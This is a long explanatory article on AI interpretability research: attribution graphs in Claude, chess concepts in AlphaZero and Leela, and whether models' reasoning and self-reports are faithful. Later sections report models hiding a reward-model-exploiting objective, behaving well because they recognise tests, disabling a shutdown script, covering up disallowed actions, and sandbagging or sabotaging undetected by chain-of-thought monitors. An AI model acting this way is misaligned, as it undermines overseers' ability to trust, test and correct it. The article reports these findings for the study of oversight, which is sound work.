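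Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the parts that matter least to the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes (mostly features) to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. That often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand. In one graph, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The model was completing an acronym, so only the word's first letter, D, mattered, and the researchers treated the three features as one.

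The graph for the Dallas prompt shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas. These combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to reach the answer both through Texas and directly.

These results describe the substitute, which might reach the same answer differently, so the last step is to change the features' activations in Claude itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Features for some places that are not US states also worked as replacements, but the researchers had to activate them more strongly.

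These tests are only partly independent of the graph. The researchers hold the model's early layers at the altered values, so any effects they measure there are bound to agree with the graph. They consider changes in Claude's answers the best evidence, because the method does not guarantee those.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". At the equals sign, some features represent the last digits of the two numbers and others their approximate size. The model then uses parallel routes to calculate the sum. One route computes its last digit, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Others estimate the sum with varying precision, and one group of features responds to totals of around 92.

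It takes both kinds of route to get the answer. If the rough estimate is from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. None of these steps resembles carrying a one, which is the method the model describes when asked.

The exact route needs an intermediate step because a single feature can't, for example, detect every sum equal to 5 and no others. Such a feature would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Each feature adds a contribution from the first number to a separate contribution from the second, and is active when the total is above a threshold. Both pairs of sums use 1 and 2 as first numbers and 3 and 4 as second numbers, so the feature's two totals add up to the same amount for each pair. If both totals in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be as well.

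The model gets round this with features that work like entries in an addition table. One is active only when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Later features can then collect all the entries that lead to an answer ending in 5.

To test the trace, the researchers reversed the activations of one group of features at a time, setting each to the negative of its original value:

| Features reversed | Claude's answer |
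|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |
| Table entry for 6 and 9 | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | Spread over a wider range |

The first change disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate mostly intact, and Claude confidently gave an answer with the right first digit and the wrong last one. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular wrong digits. The final 8 would fit 9 + 9, but by the same logic reversing "ends in 9" should have given a final 2, for 6 + 6, and it gave a 1. The better evidence is that the routes can fail separately, since suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit route.

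This account is also more general than most traces, because the researchers plotted when each feature was active across all two-digit additions. Within that small domain, the plots fully describe what each feature responds to. The activity of the last-digit features repeats every ten numbers, which fits the earlier evidence that language models use repeating waves to add.

### Choosing the rhyme first

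Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model produces one token at a time, they expected Claude to write the line more or less without considering the rhyme until it reached the end.

The researchers traced the word "rabbit" backwards and found that important parts of the circuit were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features at the word "it" represented its sound and activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features helped make "rabbit" the most likely word.

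To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and activated one for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They tried this change at each token in turn, and it affected which final word was likely only when made at the line break. This is good evidence that the model already represented a possible final word at the line break, and that this representation influenced what came later. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the planned word affected how the model wrote the rest of the line.

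The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, the method can't show whether Claude didn't plan ahead, or did plan a word but the substitute model had no feature for it.

### What a trace leaves out

The published examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They describe their examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in one context but not how often it operates elsewhere.

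The work is also slow. According to Anthropic's summary of the papers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, each prompt takes a few hours of human effort, even if it is only tens of words long. At three hours each, someone working 2,000 hours a year could study about 670 prompts, and at the reported success rate about 170 of those would be enlightening.

A more basic gap is that the graphs don't explain attention. The researchers copy Claude's attention patterns, so a graph can show that information moved from the line break to the end of the line, but not why the attention heads attended to the line break. For some tasks, this would leave out most of the explanation. In GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John", for example, a trace with fixed attention would show the name movers copying "Mary" but miss the heads that steer them away from "John". Ameisen and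 colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their acronym example, where the model had to supply the "DAG" in "NDAG" for "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" seemed to have almost no influence, perhaps because its main role was to affect attention.

Each graph also applies to only one prompt. Someone who understands why Claude answered "Austin" cannot be sure that it would handle another city the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tried to avoid this limitation by studying the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. They found that many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so those weights have no effect in practice. Counting only connections between features that tend to be active together can remove them, but it also promotes some extremely small weights. The approach worked best for addition, which involves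 relatively few features.

### Copies of the method and help from other models

Outsiders could not repeat the work on Claude, but they can now use the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library for models with public weights, along with a website, hosted by Neuronpedia, where anyone can explore the graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later described replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. Training a transcoder takes a lot of effort, but researchers can share the result, so only one group has to do it for each model. Arora and colleagues' neuron-to-neuron system needs no transcoder, so it avoids the error terms transcoders introduce.

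Language models have started to take over some of the manual work. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features and found none good enough. A more recent article in Russian, МирТесен's *LLM научились автоматически аннотировать графы атрибуции в языковых моделях*, reports that language models can now annotate the graphs automatically. This should reduce the hours per prompt, but it won't fix the error terms or the missing attention. Anthropic has worked on attention separately. In May 2026 it released HeadVis, an interactive tool for seeing what attention heads do, according to a listing of its publications, RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

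### Searching for a hidden objective

One way to test whether tools like these are useful is to hide something in a model and ask people to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this in an exercise it called an auditing game. Four teams investigated a model that other researchers had secretly trained to pursue a particular objective.

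The objective concerned reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. These graders have biases; one might, for instance, give higher marks to answers that include a list, even when a list isn't helpful. The researchers had trained the model to exploit such biases and to hide that it did, so the teams could not rely on asking it. As with the microchip, the organisers knew the right answer and could tell whether an investigation had found it.

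Sparse autoencoders contributed to this kind of search. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had disappointing results in its own tests of autoencoders, but still lists extracting a hidden goal among the things they are good for. The team thinks autoencoders help when investigators don't know what they are looking for, but that once investigators do know, it is usually better to collect examples of it and study those. This would explain why autoencoders could be useful in the game but do worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests.

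Teams in the game had to discover the model's objective, which they could do without knowing how its layers produced the behaviour. The game therefore did not test how well circuit tracing can explain a mechanism step by step. Sheshadri and colleagues have since publicly released a similar model so that others can test their own methods.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) goes further in this direction with a newer tool that uses two copies of a language model. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. If the first copy leaves out, for example, that the user seems to be a nurse, the second can't restore that information, so descriptions tend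 to become more informative during training.

On an automated version of the auditing task, AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and they could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, though the model had not written this down. The researchers needed to confirm their findings by other methods, and did, because the training rewards descriptions that the second copy can use but does not directly require them to be true or even readable. A description of what an activation contains also does not show how the model computed it.

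### Why two leading teams changed course

By the time of these later audits, the Google DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. On 1 December 2025 it announced a turn to "pragmatic interpretability" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a task to measure its progress, and tries the simplest methods first, including ones that do not look inside the model.

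The post's main example comes from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests unexpectedly dropped to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that corresponded to being tested. When they subtracted it and reran the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Even that may be too low, since subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem. The result was useful even though nobody had explained how Claude recognises a test. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones.

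In another case, DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read its written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

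Linear probes are a simpler tool, but they have their own weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how they measure how closely a model's activations point in the direction of a concept. Anthropic used one on Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model recognised tests between 8% and 17% of the time. But a probe covers only the kinds of examples its makers thought of. And if developers penalise a model in training whenever the probe detects a concept, the model may come to represent that concept in another direction that the probe misses.

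The DeepMind team said it made this decision because AI was advancing quickly and creating new problems to work on, and because the more ambitious research had produced partial successes but was still far from its goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The team was less definite in its post, where it wrote that it could not rule out success with more time and investment, and that some researchers should continue with basic science. One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for, and that asking every project to justify itself in advance would discourage such discoveries. The team accepted that this might be true, but thought too many researchers were already drawn to curiosity-driven work.

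Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. The team now concentrates on research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

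One reason is that Anthropic needs the help now. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced it, and the team has recently spent much of its effort on such cases. The company also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how its training will affect later models. Another reason is that newer models' written reasoning reveals less of what they compute, so monitoring activations directly is more urgent.

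The team still does basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training, but at several levels of description instead of always starting from the smallest parts. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains representations of emotions that influence what it writes. Researchers can test such a finding without first tracing every feature involved.

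These reasons concern what safety work needs in the next year or two, so they aren't evidence that fully understanding a network is impossible. A team that expected full understanding to take ten years might make the same choice. Other researchers have become more optimistic. Seven weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata argued that the outlook for the original project was far better than he had feared, because large numbers of AI agents could now study a network's own neurons and test explanations of them.

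## Chess programs and concepts humans did not have

All the methods described so far end with somebody putting into words what part of a network does. Cammarata could explain the neuron that responded to cats and cars because he already knew what a V shape was. A network could also use a concept that people have no name for, which would make it hard to explain even if the concept were simple. This problem is separate from the difficulty of compressing a large network into a short account.

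Chess is a good place to look for concepts humans did not have, because DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any person by learning the game entirely from playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible move and predicts the result of the game. A search program then uses the network to examine possible continuations before choosing a move. In training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the results of games.

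### Testing for concepts that people already have

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had nevertheless developed human concepts. They represented each concept as a formula that gives a number for any position. A simple formula gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated ones score the king's safety or how freely the pieces can move. The researchers took many formulas from Stockfish, an older kind of chess program, and wrote another 116 themselves.

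For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe to calculate the formula's value from the activations in one layer. They used 100,000 positions from human games for training and 30,000 others for testing, and repeated this for all 20 layers and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw position and on the activations of an untrained network. If a probe works only on the trained network, that network's calculations must have made the concept easier to read.

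Many probes worked. According to the first version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), activations from the tenth layer onwards accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Most concepts were hard to detect until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then appeared quickly. The network learned roughly what the pieces are worth between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. King safety and mobility began to matter much to its forecasts at about 32,000 steps, and the network settled on standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000.

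The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, reached similar conclusions by studying games between versions of AlphaZero before he had seen the other results. He thought the version with 16,000 steps of training misjudged what pieces were worth, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

The probes revealed less about what the second half of the network does. Their accuracy typically rose until about the tenth layer and then stayed level, although for some concepts, such as threats, it then fell. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later layers were either choosing the move or calculating something not on their list of concepts. They also used a method that needs no such list, breaking each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. Most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

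Probes could barely detect a few concepts in any layer, and a disproportionate number of these concerned pawns. This may be a limitation of the probes, because the researchers penalised them for using many activations and information about pawns may be spread over more of the board. Even a successful probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself.

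In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score had its largest errors, it was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search handles them. AlphaZero's network seems to take them into account already, which suggests that it looks at least one move ahead.

### Looking ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found stronger evidence in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They studied its network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square.

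In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, the activations at h4 should affect that choice, even though the knight never goes there. Jenner and colleagues tested this on 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve but a weaker version could not. As in the study of GPT-2 small, they swapped in activations from a slightly altered input, here one square at a time.

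In the tenth layer, swapping the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect large enough to cut a 50% probability of the right first move to 13%. Swapping the most influential other square, excluding the first move's square and the altered one, would typically have cut it only to about 37%. The researchers also found an attention head that often copies information from the second move's square back to the first move's. A probe identified the second move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

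Jenner and colleagues do not explain exactly how Leela looks ahead, or whether it compares several lines of play. They knew what to look for because human players look ahead and programmers have long written chess programs that do.

Knowing that Leela looks ahead is also not enough to predict its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Leela still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, so somebody who understood only the look-ahead would have expected it to solve them. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and Leela usually played a quieter move instead. When the researchers steered Leela away from its preference for safe play, it solved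 71.7% of the puzzles.

### Extracting concepts without a list

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people might not have. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and that AlphaZero's plans reveal which directions matter. For each position, the search program produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction *v* that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step:

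*v* · (activations in the preferred line) > *v* · (activations in the rejected line)

Suppose a layer had only three neurons. In the preferred line, their activations are 2, 5 and 1 after the first move, and 3, 6 and 1 after the second. In the rejected line, they are 3, 2 and 1, then 4, 3 and 2. Only the second neuron is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so a direction using that neuron alone would fit. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 activations, so many directions can fit. They favoured those that use few activations, and added more rejected lines to narrow the choice. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they looked for directions that are higher in the rejected line.

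To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. They then applied two filters.

The first was whether another network could learn the concept. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. The student learned faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

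The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

"New" here means poorly represented in the human games, not necessarily unknown to people. A player might understand an idea but rarely have the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues also point out that describing any concept in words will make it sound familiar, because the words already have meanings.

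In one puzzle, a grandmaster played the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, lets a black pawn attack it from h6, and then retreats to e3. This appears to waste a move, but the pawn's advance has weakened the protection around Black's king. In the main line, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had stayed on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

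A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting weaknesses to improve the placement of one's pieces, but they concede that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach 13 of these concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player got a different set of three or four concepts and first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but nobody named or explained the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

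| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. One player described an idea as useful but "not natural".

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of the average's uncertainty) of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

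A more serious weakness is that the study had no control group. The players might have learned from the examples that the answers tended to be counter-intuitive, and so looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. They could have tested it by having other grandmasters study unrelated AlphaZero positions before trying the same puzzles, similar to a comparison they made with the student network. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. They call the study a proof of concept.

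If the improvement was real, people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from a network. But the grandmasters learned from examples, much as a network does, and nobody ended up with a short description of what they had learned. They gained a skill rather than an explanation in the sense used here. A player who has learned the concept may be able to predict AlphaZero's move in a similar position without being able to tell anyone else what to look for.

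### How many concepts remain?

The filters make the surviving concepts unrepresentative of the rest. A concept survived only if another network could learn it from a fairly small set of examples, so one that took thousands might never have reached the grandmasters, who were among the best students available. The method also could not find concepts that don't correspond to a single direction, and it looked for only one concept behind each plan.

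Schut and colleagues expected many candidates to be familiar ideas or to apply only to a single position, and some may have been noise. The other 97.6% of candidates were therefore not necessarily beyond human understanding.

One rough comparison between human and machine play comes from a late layer of AlphaZero's network. Activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions there, and activations from the same number of positions in human games varied in 7,857. The difference of 412 suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, but it is not a count of concepts, because one concept may involve several directions and some directions may mean nothing. Nobody has measured how many of AlphaZero's concepts people lack, or how many of those they could learn.

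### Learning about the world from a network

In chess, researchers can check an unfamiliar idea by playing it out. A network trained on scientific data might also contain ideas that scientists lack, but it could predict well and still be wrong about how the world works. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls the record of such research mixed. Interpretability methods have found biological concepts in networks trained on proteins, for example, but these methods show what a model has learned, which may not be true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore recommends treating a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis and testing it with new data or experiments that do not depend on the model.

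*Glyph* (2026) takes a step in this direction with medical data. The researchers extracted concepts from a network's representations of patients' records and selected those associated with later disease. They automatically generated a description of each concept and tested whether it could be used to identify the concept with at least 75% accuracy. For concepts from radiology reports, 88.6% of the descriptions passed. At two other sites, 76.6% and 86.7% of the descriptions still worked.

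This is good evidence that the descriptions apply beyond one site's records, but it does not show that the links to disease are new to medicine or that the concepts reflect causes. The researchers had also expected a high pass rate for the radiology reports, because radiologists had already described the findings in words.

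## What people and models can say about their own thinking

We usually find out what other people are thinking by asking them. Language models can also answer questions about themselves, unlike AlphaZero, whose concepts researchers had to extract from its activations. If models described their own workings accurately, researchers could skip much of the work covered in the previous sections.

### How well people explain themselves

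In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people did not know what had influenced them. In one, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

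In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions they thought were unrelated. Those who had learned "ocean" with "moon" were more likely to name Tide when the researchers asked for a detergent. Across several such questions, the word pairs raised the share of these answers from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

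Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause. When outsiders read about an experiment and guessed what had influenced the participants, their guesses closely resembled the participants' own reports.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. One man explained that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. People explained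 the swapped choices with about as much confidence and detail as their real ones.

Critics soon pointed out a weakness in the earlier experiments. The effect of position appears only in a comparison of many shoppers, so no single shopper could have seen it. Half of the students who named Tide after learning "ocean" and "moon" would presumably have named it anyway, so some of them may have given the right reason. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the moment, but make errors when researchers ask later or ask about causes. For example, a person multiplying 24 by 36 in their head can say each intermediate result aloud.

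Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participant recall in detail how they had decided. After these interviews, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The interview may have just fixed the chosen face in their memory, so the result is better evidence that careful questioning helps people notice swaps than that they can find the causes of their choices.

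### What models leave out of their reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to make the kind of mistake that Nisbett and Wilson found in people. It adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but says that it carried the one, which is how people explain addition in the texts it learned from. However, Claude gives this explanation after the answer. Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and this might be more like the thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon studied.

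The way transformers work gives us reason to expect a chain of thought to be informative. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through the layers once, and the last layer's result can get back to the first layer only by becoming a token, which the model then reads. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to go through the text. The position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* reports that, in four families of models, limiting the length of the chain of thought harmed reasoning that combines several steps but not simple pattern matching. So models use what they write, though they may still leave out something that influenced them.

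Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Some answers change by chance, so they corrected for this using how often models switched to answers the hint had not suggested.

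Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. When the hint said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Claude's reasoning was on average longer when it left out the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could earn a high score by following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so on fewer than 2%.

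The design resembles Nisbett and Wilson's, but individual cases are easier to check with models. Researchers can give the same unchanged model the same question without the hint, whereas a shopper who has already judged the stockings will remember them. The test's weakness is that following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down, while a complicated plan would be harder to leave out of the written reasoning.

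### Less to read in 2026

That protection weakens as models solve more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research measured this with maths problems that a model had to answer immediately. It rated each problem by how long Claude Opus 4.5 estimated a typical contestant in an American school competition would need. Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems rated at about three and a half minutes, and the length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest large model, solves more without writing out its reasoning. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, on his blog thezvi, that it also has stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, though Anthropic does not think they are strong enough to invalidate its safety arguments.

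Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, describes it as one of the most capable models the company has tested at this. Forkast reports that OpenAI's score for the same kind of control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could also shape it to mislead a reader.

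OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that its chain of thought reveals less about what it is doing. Astra is less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The company called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

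Forkast also reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which activations generally pass through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. OpenAI's overview does not mention this technique. If Forkast is right, Astra can perform more successive steps between tokens, so it has to do less of its work in text.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But any monitor that relies on written reasoning will raise fewer flags when that reasoning becomes less revealing, even if behaviour stays the same. In a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be weighed alongside the limits of monitoring. The company also says it counts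 reasoning about how a grader will score the model only when the model writes it down.

### Inserting a thought and asking about it

To test whether a model can report its own internal state, researchers need to know what that state is. Jack Lindsey therefore added known concepts to models' activations, in work that Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) summarises. To isolate the concept of text in capital letters, for example, he recorded a model's activations on a passage in capitals and subtracted its activations on the same passage in ordinary type. He then added the difference to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

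A model with the concept "bread" inserted into its activations might start writing about bread, read its own words and infer that it was thinking about bread. Lindsey therefore counted only answers in which the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept. Opus 4.1 met this standard about 20% of the time when the concept was inserted at the best layer and strength. The model detected nothing if the insertion was too weak and became confused if it was too strong.

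In 100 control runs with no concept injected, Opus 4.1 never reported an injected thought. To check whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also injected concepts while asking questions whose answer was plainly no, and the model still said no.

A second experiment resembles the photograph trick. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, it more often replied that it had meant the word and gave an invented reason. So the model seems to have checked the word against some record of its earlier state, and altering that record could make it answer wrongly. Johansson's participants mostly failed to make such a check with the photographs.

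These results show that a model's reports can sometimes depend on its activations. But detecting a large artificial disturbance is much easier for a model than explaining how its own layers add two numbers, and the model usually failed even to detect the disturbance.

### Which activations can a model put into words?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which appeared in July 2026, Anthropic researchers looked for the activations that a model is in a position to talk about. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the chance of each word appearing, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts. If a change makes "rabbit" likelier in many kinds of text, the average is large. If it does so only in one odd poem, averaging mostly removes it. Leaving out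 some rescaling, the calculation for each layer is

word scores = W × J × activation

where J holds the average effects on the model's final layer, and W holds the fixed weights that turn the final layer's numbers into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a readable list.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its visible answer contained only the count. The lens also picked up "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

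Only a small part of what the model represents shows up in this way. When the researchers suppressed that part, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work outside awareness, and that a person can report, and reason with, only the few results that enter a shared workspace. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding exciting in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), because the model's initial design did not separate a workspace from the other processes. The Anthropic researchers take no position on whether any of this involves experience.

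One experiment tested whether a model reasons with the same representations it would use to speak. Researchers trained the model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement.

If this picture is right, it could explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly describes how it adds. Its features for last digits and rough totals may operate outside the part it can report, much as the position of the stockings influenced the shoppers without their knowing. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models. The lens also handles only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

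Models also don't always report what they can. During some safety tests, the lens picked up "fake" and "fictional" even though the model had not mentioned that it might be in a test. Removing these representations sometimes made the model behave maliciously, much as subtracting the direction for being tested had done in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Checking a translation of the activations

The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 do not need the model's cooperation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score how well one copy of the model can rebuild activations from the other copy's written descriptions, as the fraction of the variation it recovers:

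score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 10 and the average squared error of the rebuilt activations is 3, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

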